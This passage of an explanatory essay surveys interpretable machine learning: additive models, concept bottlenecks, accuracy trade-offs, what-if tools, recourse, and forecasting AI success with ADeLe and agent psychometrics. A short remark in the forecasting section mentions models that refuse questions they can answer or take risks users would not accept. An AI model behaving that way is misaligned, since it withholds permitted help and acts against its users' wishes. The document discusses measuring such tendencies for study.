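Mumuni and Mumuni report that pairwise terms can make additive models substantially more accurate while keeping them readable. The best-known program for fitting these models is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small corrections. *GAMI-Net* (2020) describes a version that learns the curves with neural networks. It predicted about as well as the EBM on 20 datasets, and it is likely to do better when the true curves are smooth and worse when they have steps.

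A study of pneumonia shows why such curves are useful. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This pattern was present in the data because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to hospital, often to intensive care, where the extra treatment more than made up for the danger. A hospital that followed the model would have sent asthma patients home.

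Ordinary accuracy tests could not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients in the test data had received the same extra care. The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the researchers decided against using it because it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to the data with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They fitted an additive model with pairwise terms, which was about as accurate as the best black-box models they tried. It also scored asthma as lowering the risk, but this time the error was visible in the graph for that term. An expert could delete the term or redraw its graph without changing the rest of the model. But someone with medical knowledge still has to look at the graph and recognize that it is absurd as a guide to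 treatment.

### Concept bottlenecks

The inputs in these examples mean something to a person, but the inputs to an image model are the brightness values of thousands of pixels, and a rule about a single pixel would be useless. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, argue for addressing such problems with neural networks that are interpretable by design, rather than with post-hoc explanations or a return to traditional models.

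A *concept bottleneck model* is one such design. It splits the work into two steps:

image → named concepts → output

Koh and colleagues introduced the term in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested the idea on X-rays of knees with arthritis. A neural network first estimates features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. A second, much simpler model then grades the severity of the arthritis from those estimates alone. To train the system, developers need images that people have labelled with these features as well as the severity grade.

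A doctor who sees a bone spur that the network missed can change that concept from "no" to "yes", and the second model recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the network's estimates with the correct values, the typical error in the grade fell by about a quarter. Users of an ordinary neural network can reject its answer, but they can't correct the mistaken observation behind it.

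Most of the model is still a black box, because nobody can see how the first step finds a bone spur. A person can work out the output in advance from the concept values, but not from the X-ray alone. The design helps most when people can easily check the concepts themselves.

A subtler problem is *leakage*, in which a concept's value carries information unrelated to its name. The network usually passes on each concept as a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose a lender's network reads bank statements and gives two applicants, both clearly with low debt, 0.91 and 0.93 for "low debt". If the developers trained both steps together, the network may have learned to use the second decimal place to encode something else, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, and the second step may have learned to act on it. The lender would then attribute the decision to debt when it also depended on neighbourhood.

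Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts: whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit, the correct value of both concepts is "no", so the second step should do no better than guessing. It did considerably better because the fractions carried information about the digit's shape.

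Developers can block this leakage by rounding every concept estimate to 0 or 1. They can also train the second step on people's labels instead of the network's estimates, so it never learns to use the hidden signals. Both tend to reduce accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something that matters. A drop in accuracy after rounding may therefore mean that the earlier accuracy depended partly on leakage.

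Rudin favours another design for images, the prototype network. During training, it picks out parts of example pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It then classifies a new picture by scoring how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and adding up the scores. These comparisons are the model's actual calculation, but nobody can read how the network measures similarity.

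### Putting the reasoning in place before the case arrives

Rudin's advice is harder to follow with large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) says that the advice depends on being free to choose between a readable model and a black box, and that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." For example, a black box may be the only software that can read letters and bank statements for a public agency. Leonelli proposes letting the language model read the documents but not make the decisions.

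The decision would come from a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Experts and officials would draw it up before the system handled any cases. Anyone could inspect it, but changing it would require authorization.

Leonelli works through an imaginary claim for benefits. In the diagram, four conditions lead to eligibility: employment, income, residency and contribution record.

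1. The language model reads the file. It reports with high confidence that the applicant is unemployed, but it also finds weak signs of a regular income.
2. The Bayesian network contains a link between employment and income, so it registers that these two findings fit together badly.
3. The system asks the language model to look again, this time only at the evidence about income.
4. The second reading finds no regular income, and the network calculates an 87% probability that the applicant is eligible.

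The applicant can then challenge a particular step, for instance by showing that the system got her contribution record wrong. With a post-hoc explanation, Leonelli argues, she would be challenging an approximation made by a separate program.

This is much like a concept bottleneck with a language model as the first step, and it has the same weak point. Applicants could study the diagram before applying, but they couldn't foresee how the language model would interpret their documents. Leonelli acknowledges that nobody yet has a reliable way to translate ordinary language into the diagram's variables, or to convert a language model's confidence into the probabilities the network needs. A badly drawn diagram would also produce convincing records of wrong decisions. The framework is a research plan, and the benefits claim example illustrates it but doesn't test it.

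### Does readability cost accuracy?

Every one of these designs limits what a model can compute, so it seems that they must give up some accuracy. Rudin calls this a myth when the data consist of meaningful facts about each case. Her theoretical reason concerns the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains all the models whose loss, or total error, is within a small margin of the best:

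R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the set of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the margin.

In the loan example, there are 256 ways of approving or refusing eight kinds of applicant. If we accept any model that differs from the lender on at most two of the eight, 37 of the 256 qualify. One of them is "approve anyone with low debt", which is even simpler than the lender's rule. Another is "refuse everyone", so the margin has to be small for the idea to be useful.

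Real data often allow a large Rashomon set even with a small margin. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, which no model can predict from those records, and a few thousand cases can't separate two models that are almost equally good. A large and varied set probably includes some complicated models that a simple model can approximate closely. If the approximation is close enough, the simple model's loss is also within the margin, so it belongs to the set too. Rudin considers similar accuracy from very different algorithms on the same data a sign of a large set.

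The argument makes a simple, accurate model likely but doesn't guarantee one. All the accurate models for a task might depend on a pattern that no short rule can capture. Even when a simple model exists, finding it may take a lot of computing, as Rudin admits. So researchers have to settle the question by comparing models on real tasks.

When Cynthia Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more from being able to read the models, because this exposed errors in the data that they could correct. In a 2018 competition on credit scoring, the organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead entered an additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

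Wider surveys mostly find that explicable models often lose little accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much older finding by David Hand that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". INSEAD Knowledge describes a comparison on nearly 100 datasets in which using a more explainable model caused no loss of accuracy on almost 70% of them, but did reduce accuracy on the rest.

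How accuracy is measured also matters. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), trained models to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of its students and tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. So they measured both overall accuracy and how often each model was right about the quarter of cases it ranked highest.

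| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, all predictions | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, all predictions | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The two models are almost equally accurate overall. But an assessor who can visit only the top quarter of the houses would waste noticeably more visits with the interpretable model.

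The gap also varies widely between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven, using a score averaged over the possible answers, with a maximum of 1. On four, the better of a decision tree and a simple weighted sum came within 0.04 of the best black box. On the other three, it trailed by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.19. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, reduced the largest gap to 0.004. A bad result for decision trees therefore doesn't show that every interpretable model would do badly.

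Recent benchmarks are less favourable to Rudin. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept the 51 that best represented real prediction tasks, and ranked 16 kinds of model on them by Elo rating. A 400-point lead means that the higher-rated model should win about 91% of the time, and the scale is fixed so that a random forest, a standard black box, scores 1000. The EBM scored 1292, well above the random forest, but LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, scored 1532, and RealMLP, a neural network, scored 1569. Those ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM about 80% of the time and RealMLP would beat it about 83% of the time.

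Black-box models have since widened their lead. The new leaders are *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks already trained on many tables, most of them artificial. Given a new table, they make predictions from its labelled rows without further training. In the rankings in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), one such network, EXAONE-Tabular, scores 1747, while CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, scores 1382. By the end of October 2026, when Cheng, Gao and colleagues published *TabAbax*, the list had grown to 99 methods and the top rating had risen to about 1957.

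These ratings are good evidence that the most accurate models for tabular data are now black boxes. They don't show how much accuracy someone would lose by choosing an interpretable model, because Elo depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that always lost by a tenth of a percent would have a very low rating. A hospital or lender would need to know the actual difference in accuracy on its own data, which Rudin's weaker rule would require developers to report.

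With images, the loss of accuracy from an explicable design depends on the task. Koh and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models graded knee X-rays about as accurately as an ordinary network. When identifying 200 species of bird, the ordinary network misclassified about 17% of the photographs. The bottleneck model misclassified about 20% when its two steps were trained together and 24% when they were trained separately. Separate training gives less opportunity for leakage. Rudin describes prototype networks as about as accurate as the black boxes they come from.

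The accuracy gap between readable and opaque models is clearer for text. Maas and colleagues (2011) published a collection of 50,000 film reviews and found that a weighted sum of word counts could tell favourable from unfavourable ones about 88% of the time. By 2019, Sun and colleagues had reached about 95% with BERT, an early language model, cutting the errors by more than half. A weighted sum can't easily handle a sentence such as "I expected to hate this", where the meaning depends on how the words fit together. Some researchers are now trying to make language models readable, for example by building them around named concepts or with far fewer connections.

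When a black box performs better, users must choose between better performance and a model they can understand. *Stop comparing spells*, an article on quantitative medicine, imagines two models that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and catches 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

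Rudin's proposed rule would allow the second model, since the rule applies only where a readable model does equally well. *Stop comparing spells* replies that such gaps in performance often arise because developers have put too little work into the readable alternative. That is plausible, as black boxes are usually quicker to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for very compact models take much longer to train. Accuracy also varied widely. When the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas did best, and simple weighted sums ranked near the bottom. Developers who try only a weighted sum before choosing a black box therefore haven't properly tested whether a readable model would do as well.

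But even if more effort would close the gap, that doesn't help a patient in intensive care now. The 85% figure would also need checking, because the pneumonia models did well in testing too, and a model with hundreds of variables has many more places where a problem like the asthma one could go unnoticed.

### Readable in form but hard to read

A model can belong to an interpretable type and still be hard to understand. Besides measuring accuracy, Bell and colleagues surveyed 168 people in education and 168 in real estate. Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model, and tried to predict an output and name the most important input. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two types on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

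One likely reason is that everyone saw a short summary of which inputs mattered most, but people with an interpretable model also got a formula or a diagram of a decision tree, which may have distracted them. The survey took about ten minutes, which is a fair approximation of how a busy official uses a model, but not of how an auditor with a week to spend would look for something like the asthma error. The auditor could find that error in the formula or the tree, because they are the model, whereas a summary of a black box might leave it out. So the study casts doubt on whether interpretable models are easier for everyone, but it doesn't undermine Rudin's point about faithfulness.

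Even a clear rule is hard to use if its inputs are obscure. Applicants can't use the rule "Approve if low debt and no missed payments" unless they know how much debt counts as low and whether a mortgage is included. Credit models may also use the outputs of other models as inputs, such as a score from a credit agency. Mumuni and Mumuni add that developers often rescale or transform inputs before training, which can change their meaning. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) distinguishes transparency from understanding because readers need background knowledge to make sense of what they see.

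Rudin's claim about accuracy assumes meaningful inputs, and she considers creating them part of the developer's job. The lender could publish its definition of low debt next to the rule. That reply works for loans but helps little with images, where someone first has to turn the pixels into concepts.

A model's size can also make it hard to read. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) note in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that by the 1970s, computer systems made entirely of human-written rules were already too complex for their users to follow. An additive model with 30 inputs has 435 possible pairs of inputs, each of which could have its own grid. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels of questions because deeper trees usually have hundreds or thousands of branching points and endpoints.

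Even a small decision tree can give longer explanations than necessary. Suppose the lender's tree checks income first, then debt, then missed payments. An applicant with a steady income, low debt and a missed payment would find all three facts on the path to her refusal, although the missed payment alone is enough to refuse her. *No silver bullet* shows that explanations read off by hand can contain any number of such unnecessary facts, and concludes that interpretable models need computed explanations too. For decision trees and rule lists, a program can very quickly find an explanation in which every fact is needed.

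Rudin also argues that even a large model can give short explanations of individual decisions. Suppose a lender has hundreds of grounds for refusal, such as "a short credit history and at least one bad debt". A refused applicant needs to see only the ground that applied to her, which is a complete and accurate reason however long the list is. But this works only after a refusal. Someone who wants to know before applying whether she would get the loan has to check every ground, and it would be far quicker to enter her details into a program that runs the model.

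## The case for showing people in advance what a system will do

A program that runs the lender's model on the details an applicant types in would show her the decision before she applied, even if she couldn't read the model. Shneiderman wants designers to build more tools of this kind. In an interview on the podcast Experiencing Data, he called this strategy "prevention". If people can see what happens at each step, they won't get confused or need an explanation afterwards.

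He gave two familiar examples. Amazon's checkout takes customers through seven steps, and TurboTax guides users through the much more complicated task of preparing a US tax return. In both, users can see where they are and go back to change an answer. He had seen few successes with post-hoc methods such as LIME and Shapley values, and said it took him a long time to find even one good user interface for them.

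In the post-hoc version of the mortgage example from his slides, an applicant submits a form and gets a report on the decision. In the prospective version, she moves sliders for inputs such as loan size and income, and the likely result changes as she moves them. If a slightly smaller loan would be approved, she can find that out in seconds and ask for that amount. With the post-hoc report, she would learn this only after a refusal, and only if the report includes it.

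Shneiderman still thinks it is useful to review what a system did. In the same slides, he calls for a "flight data recorder for every robot" so that engineers can study failures and near misses. He objects to giving ordinary users a report afterward when they could have had a tool that showed them in advance what the system would do.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. In that review, explanations that adapt as the user interacts with them did the most to help people make sense of a system, but developers used them least.

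### Exploring an imitation of the model

A what-if screen runs into practical problems with many black boxes. A model may be too slow to respond to every click, and it normally needs a value for every input, when the user may want to ask about only one or two. Nair and Tommasi get round both problems by letting people explore a surrogate. Theirs is a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Leonelli proposes for making decisions, but here it imitates a model that already exists. The system works as follows:

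1. The developers take a set of past cases and run the black box on each one to get its outputs. If the outputs are numbers, they sort them into bands.
2. A program looks for statistical dependencies among the inputs and outputs and draws them as arrows. Experts can also draw the arrows themselves.
3. The program fills in a table of probabilities for each variable, given the variables whose arrows lead to it (its *parents*).
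4. A user clicks on the values she wants to ask about and leaves the rest blank.
5. The network calculates how likely each output is, given those values, and updates the screen.

The calculation rests on one formula, in which the probability of any complete case is a product with one factor per variable:

P(whole case) = product over all variables v of P(v | parents of v)

To answer a partial query, the program adds up the probabilities of all the complete cases that fit it.

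The loan model can serve as the black box. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady income. Three-quarters of those have low debt, compared with a quarter of the others. Half of applicants have no missed payments, whatever their other answers. The network then needs an arrow between income and debt, and arrows from debt and payment record to the decision:

P(S, D, M, decision) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(M) × P(decision | D, M)

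| What the user enters | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| Low debt | 50% |
| Low debt and no missed payments | 100% |
| Steady income | 37.5% |
| No steady income | 12.5% |

The last two rows are correct, though surprising, because income never changes a decision in this model. People with a steady income are more likely to have low debt, which does affect decisions. Nair counts the inclusion of such indirect effects as an advantage, and it does help somebody who wants to know how people like her usually fare. But it can mislead somebody looking for advice. An arrow in the network shows that two things go together, and steady income and low debt may do so only because older applicants tend to have both. In that case, finding a steady job wouldn't improve an applicant's chances.

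The tool helps people look ahead, but it only approximates a finished model. To keep the network fast, Nair and Tommasi tried limiting the number of parents per variable, using only the most important inputs, and letting experts fix the structure. They found that these shortcuts did little harm to the surrogate's performance. A user still can't tell from the screen whether the surrogate and the original model disagree about her own case.

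The surrogate also copies the original's faults. The public demonstration used models that forecast how many people will be forced to leave their homes, for agencies that plan aid. Two of the models predicted whether the number would pass 75,000, which the UN refugee agency informally treats as a crisis. They predicted too few crises, but could still be 97.2% and 98.03% accurate on the years after 2015 because most cases are not crises. Exploring the surrogate is therefore useful for learning what the model is likely to forecast, provided the aid planner remembers that the forecast may be too low.

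### Asking the model itself

If the lender lets people query the real model, no one has to approximate it. Suppose the earlier applicant, who answers yes to all three questions and scores 90, wants to know what would happen if she missed a payment before the lender made its decision. The model would give her a score of 50, and the lender would refuse her.

Feature attribution would have given her a different impression. Her payment record has a Shapley value of 20, measured against an applicant who answers no to everything. Subtracting 20 from her score of 90 leaves 70, which is above the cut-off of 60. The same subtraction gives a wrong result for debt.

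| Change to one answer | 90 minus the Shapley value | Actual score | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loses her steady income | 70 | 70 | Approved |
| Her debt is no longer low | 60 | 40 | Refused |
| She misses a payment | 70 | 50 | Refused |

All three figures in the second column are high enough for approval, but the lender would refuse her in two of the three cases. The Shapley values are correct, but they split the 40-point bonus between debt and payment record, and an applicant who stops qualifying on one of them loses all 40 points. Income and payment record have the same Shapley value, although only the payment record could lead the lender to refuse her.

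What-if queries are also limited because they show only the effects of changes people think to try. For example, a refused applicant with a steady income, high debt and a missed payment might score 40. If she tests the effect of paying off her debt, her score rises to 50, which is still a refusal. If she instead tests a clean payment record, it stays at 40. She might reasonably conclude that neither change is worth the trouble, yet making both would raise her score to 90. She would probably find this combination if there were only three inputs, but probably not if there were 30.

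Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, object that most what-if tools show users how the output responds but not why. Their own tool makes predictions with a *causal model*, a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another, and shows users the diagram. When a user sets a variable, the program deletes the arrows leading into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value, and then works out the effects along the remaining arrows. A purely statistical network lacks this step. If age affects both income and debt, setting income to "steady" doesn't change debt, and the applicant sees that the job wouldn't help.

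Before building their tool, Hoque and Mueller interviewed ten people about services such as credit card approval. Most said they would change their entries repeatedly and watch what happened, which is the behaviour Shneiderman's proposal relies on. In a later study, 18 lay users made 47% fewer changes to variables that had no effect on the outcome when they used the tool than when they used SHAP. The study was small, and the method depends on someone drawing the diagram's arrows correctly. Several diagrams can fit the same data equally well, so the software needs an expert's help to choose between them.

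People may also not explore even when they can. *Foresee* (2026) describes software that previews the consequences of each step in a practical task. During its development, users read the consequences already on the screen but made little use of optional ways to explore further. The final design therefore shows the consequences beside the current instruction and, at two points, requires the user to choose between methods before continuing. This resembles TurboTax more than a panel of sliders. The users' behavior suggests that the step-by-step part of Shneiderman's proposal may matter more than free exploration, at least for people who just want to finish a task.

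### Finding the change that would work

A program can search for a change to the input that would have changed the output. A *counterfactual explanation* states such a change, as in "If your debt had been low, we would have approved the loan". *Recourse* turns that explanation into advice on how to get a different decision next time. The advice usually comes after a refusal, so it is post-hoc for that decision, but it is useful for what it implies about the next one.

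Finding the best advice is a minimization problem. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, write it as

I* = the plan I that minimizes c(I, x, w), subject to h(I(x)) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the applicant's current details, h is the model, and I is a plan, meaning a sequence of changes such as "reduce your monthly spending by $100". I(x) is what her details would be after the plan. The condition requires the model to give a different decision on the new details. The cost c depends on the plan, her current details and w, her own preferences about which changes are hard. The solution is the plan with the lowest c that would turn the refusal into an approval.

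For the applicant with 40 points, any successful plan must include both low debt and a clean payment record, and a program that checks combinations will find it immediately. The search is much harder in larger models because the number of combinations grows quickly. No known method can guarantee finding the best plan in a reasonable time for every case, so programs usually look for a good one instead.

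The plan that requires the least change is useless if a person can't carry it out. Nobody can become younger, and an applicant can't undo a missed payment, though she may be able to wait until it is too old to count. The program therefore needs a list of the inputs that people can change. In their loan experiment, Esfahani and colleagues marked only 31 of the 104 attributes as changeable, but the model used all 104. A model like that may reject some people for whom no plan exists. The program should tell them so, rather than advise them to earn another $100 a month when that wouldn't change the decision.

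Changing one input can also change another. Someone who pays off a debt from her savings lowers both, and if the model counts savings in her favor, she may end up no better off. A program that treats the inputs as independent won't account for this. It needs something like Hoque and Mueller's causal diagram, with the same risk that the diagram is wrong.

Preferences are also hard to measure. One applicant might easily spend less but be unable to earn more, while another is in the opposite position, and few people can express this as a number. Esfahani and colleagues tried a guided approach in which the program proposes a plan and the user rates it and says how achievable each change would be. The program then revises its estimate of how hard each change is for her before proposing another plan. They compared this with an exploratory screen where users could alter any changeable input themselves.

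Twelve people, recruited through a local university, each played two fictional applicants, using a different screen for each. None of the differences in their ratings was statistically significant, which is unsurprising in such a small group. Their comments are more informative. Participants liked the freedom of the exploratory screen, but none made elaborate use of it, and some found it slow or confusing. *Foresee* found much the same in a quite different setting.

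Another problem with all recourse is that it assumes the model will stay the same. Suppose an applicant with no steady income, high debt and a clean payment record scores 20. The lender advises her to bring down her debt, which would raise her score to 70. This takes her a year. Meanwhile, the lender has had more defaults than it expected and has raised the cut-off to 75, so it refuses her when she applies again with a score of 70.

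The advice was faithful to the model when the lender gave it, so no test of faithfulness would have caught the problem. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposes one remedy, a method that looks for changes that would still work if the model shifted by up to a chosen amount. In this example it might tell her to find a steady income too, for a score of 90. The drawback is that everyone gets more demanding advice, including people for whom the easier plan would have been enough. The lender could instead promise to judge her by the old cut-off for a year, but it would then bear the cost, and it raised the cut-off because it was losing money.

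### Forecasting success without opening the model

Sliders and recourse need a list of inputs, but a language model accepts any text, which nobody can explore one variable at a time. Researchers in an area called Predictable AI ask only whether such a system's output will be good.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out the programme, using the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. On this view, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. Researchers try to predict a *validity indicator* rather than the whole output. A validity indicator is any measurable result that people care about, such as whether an answer is correct or a journey safe. Predicting the whole output would be pointless for a system that writes speeches or proofs, since people use it to get something they couldn't have produced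 themselves.

A second example is a set of six self-driving cars that each succeed 62.5% of the time. Car A has trouble on winding roads and car B in fog. Cars C and D respond to both conditions in a regular way. The failures of cars E and F follow no obvious pattern. Average performance doesn't distinguish the six, but a passenger with a straight road ahead knows that she can take car A, while she can't predict whether car E will succeed on any given trip.

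The paper measures this difference with a quantity it calls unpredictability. In its simplest version, this is

Q = the minimum over forecasters p̂ in F of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

The forecaster p̂ estimates the probability of success V for a task i, a system s and a user u. The result v is 1 for success and 0 for failure. S is a penalty for errors, such as (p̂ − v)², and F is the set of forecasters that someone could feasibly build. Q is the average penalty for the best forecaster in F.

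If every trip either succeeds or fails, a forecaster that always answers "62.5%" has an average penalty of 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625², or about 0.23. If car A succeeds on every straight road and fails on every winding one, a forecaster that looks at the road has an average penalty of 0. No simple forecaster improves much on 0.23 for car E. Someone might find the pattern with more data or another measurement, and Q would then fall, because it depends on the forecasters as well as the car.

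A car that always crashes also has a Q of 0, so predictability is useful only if the system also performs well. The paper combines the two in the *validity envelope*, the largest range of conditions in which the system succeeds often enough and the forecasts are accurate enough. Car A's envelope is straight roads. An unreliable system can be useful as long as people keep it inside its envelope.

Unlike the other prospective tools, this works for systems that nobody can read, and the forecaster can use information that the system never sees, such as how other systems did on similar tasks. But it predicts only whether the output will be good, and the person affected often wants to know what the output will be. If a forecaster says that a lender's model correctly judges 95% of applications like a given applicant's, the lender can plan around that, but the applicant still doesn't know whether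 she will get the loan.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), the most developed forecasting method of this kind. Microsoft's April 2026 post *ADeLe* reports that the paper was published in *Nature*. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answered correctly, so it is a poor guide to how the model will do on other questions. ADeLe is meant to make results transferable by describing tasks and models in the same terms.

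The 18 scales cover abilities such as attention and reasoning, areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and other factors such as how common a task is on the internet. A language model uses written rubrics to rate each task's demands from 0 to 5 on every scale. In an example from Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, a simple mathematics question might get a 1 for formal knowledge, while one that requires advanced expertise could get a 5.

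Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 63 tasks from 20 existing benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports 16,108 questions in the collection, which makes 289,944 ratings.

They then ran 15 language models on the collection and, for each scale, plotted how often each model succeeded at each level of demand. Success falls as demand rises, and a model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with an ability of 3 in formal knowledge should manage about half of the tasks at that level and fewer of those rated 4. The 18 abilities form the model's profile. A separate program, called an assessor, uses the ratings of a new task's demands to estimate the chance that a given model will succeed.

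The forecasts were about 88% accurate for models including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B, which Microsoft reports is better than traditional methods. How good that is depends on how often the models succeed. Always forecasting success would be 85% accurate for a model that gets 85% of tasks right, so 88% would be a small improvement there, but it would be impressive for a model that gets half of them right. The 15 models are also old. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and today's leading models can do far harder tasks. The scales have no upper limit, so the method can in principle work for newer models, but only if researchers keep finding tasks hard enough to measure them.

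ADeLe comes closer to an explanation than most forecasts do. It can attribute a likely failure to a particular demand, such as a need for more specialized knowledge than the model has shown. The ratings also exposed problems in the benchmarks. For example, civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required specialized knowledge, so a model could fail them and still reason well. But ADeLe's explanations come from comparing tasks with past results, so they describe what the model has been able to do, not the computation that produced a particular answer.

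Later work has extended the approach to *agents*, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as fixing a fault in a program. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts whether agents will succeed at new coding tasks. It borrows from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates at the same time. In its simplest form, with an agent's ability divided into a part for the language model and a part for its *scaffold* (the software that runs the model and gives it tools), the formula is

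P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − model ability − scaffold ability))

The model's ability and the scaffold's ability add together, so a developer can estimate how a new pairing will perform from how each performed in other pairings. For a new task, the developer has to estimate the difficulty from the task's features. The problem statement helps, and the existing code, the tests and the correct solution help further. Someone facing a real problem doesn't have the correct solution, so forecasts that use it are better suited to designing benchmarks than to deciding whether to give an agent a job.

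*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a forecaster that uses only properties of the task and scores 0.841 on coding tasks it had not seen. This score is the probability that the forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The forecaster does as well as some systems that watch most of the agent's work before judging it.

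The result appears to favor forecasting in advance, but the paper also uses it to question what the systems that watch a run are detecting. If they score no better than a forecaster that never sees the run, they may be recognizing hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. Difficulty is the right thing to predict for someone deciding which model to use or whether to attempt a task at all. It doesn't help a supervisor decide whether to stop an agent halfway through, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another.

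Forecasts of success also leave out what a system tends to do with its abilities. A model that can answer a question may still refuse to, or it may take a risk that its user would not have accepted. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues for measuring these tendencies, which it calls propensities, alongside ability.

### Could certified performance replace explanation?

People may not need a system explained if experts can establish how well it performs and where. The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a think tank, made a version of this argument in comments to NIST. It imagined two systems that predict rain, one that is right nine times out of ten but gives no reasons, and another that is right seven times out of ten and lists the factors behind its forecast. Most people deciding whether to carry an umbrella would choose the first. Drivers also rely on fuel injectors and anti-lock brakes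 every day, though few know how they work.

The same comments cite a 2019 experiment in which 327 people used systems for detecting offensive tweets. People trusted the more accurate systems more, but adding an explanation to a highly accurate one reduced their trust, even when the explanation was correct. This is evidence about what makes people trust a system, though, and people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

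Afroogh and colleagues avoid that difficulty by separating trust, which is a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which rests on consistent results that others can check. They want expert communities to certify AI systems by testing the systems' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about what goes on inside. Medicine already works somewhat like this, since regulators can approve a drug on the evidence of trials even when nobody is sure how it works.

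They also argue that explaining a black box with a second model is self-defeating, because people have no good reason to believe the second model unless it matches the original completely, in which case the original was never a black box. Fleisher's defence of imperfect models is one answer. Another is that the argument applies only to explanations that come from an approximation. It gives no reason to deny an applicant a what-if query on the lender's real model, or to avoid models people can read, which Afroogh and colleagues still support.

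Certification tests how well a model performs, which is what people ultimately depend on. This is a serious advantage over every kind of explanation, because a faithful explanation of a bad model doesn't make it any better. But a certificate describes performance over many cases, not whether a particular decision was right. A loan applicant who hears that the lender's model is right 95% of the time can't tell whether her case is in the other 5%, and has nothing to put in a complaint or appeal. If the lender had entered her debts wrongly, a reason such as "your debt is too high" would let her notice.

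Certificates also hold only for the conditions that somebody tested. The pneumonia models did well in testing despite the asthma error. Experts comparing the predictions with medical knowledge could have caught the error only if one of them had thought to check asthma, whereas anyone reading through the additive model would have come across it.

The Center for Data Innovation itself told NIST that developers can't foresee every harmful use of their systems because they don't know in what circumstances others will use them. The Center raised this as an objection to making systems recognize their own limits, but it applies equally to a certificate issued before a system is deployed. A hospital or lender would have to repeat the tests on its own cases, and do so again whenever the model or its users changed.

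The best answer supporters of certification have is the validity envelope, under which a system is certified for stated conditions and not used outside them. This works for car A, because everybody can see whether a road is winding. It works less well when nobody has realized that a condition matters. A certificate for the manufacturing-defect detector that Kauffmann and colleagues studied might well have specified the camera and the lighting, but it is unlikely to have specified the method of resizing the photographs. The researchers had reason to test that method because of what they had learned from their post-hoc explanations.

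## Whether explanations match what the model computes

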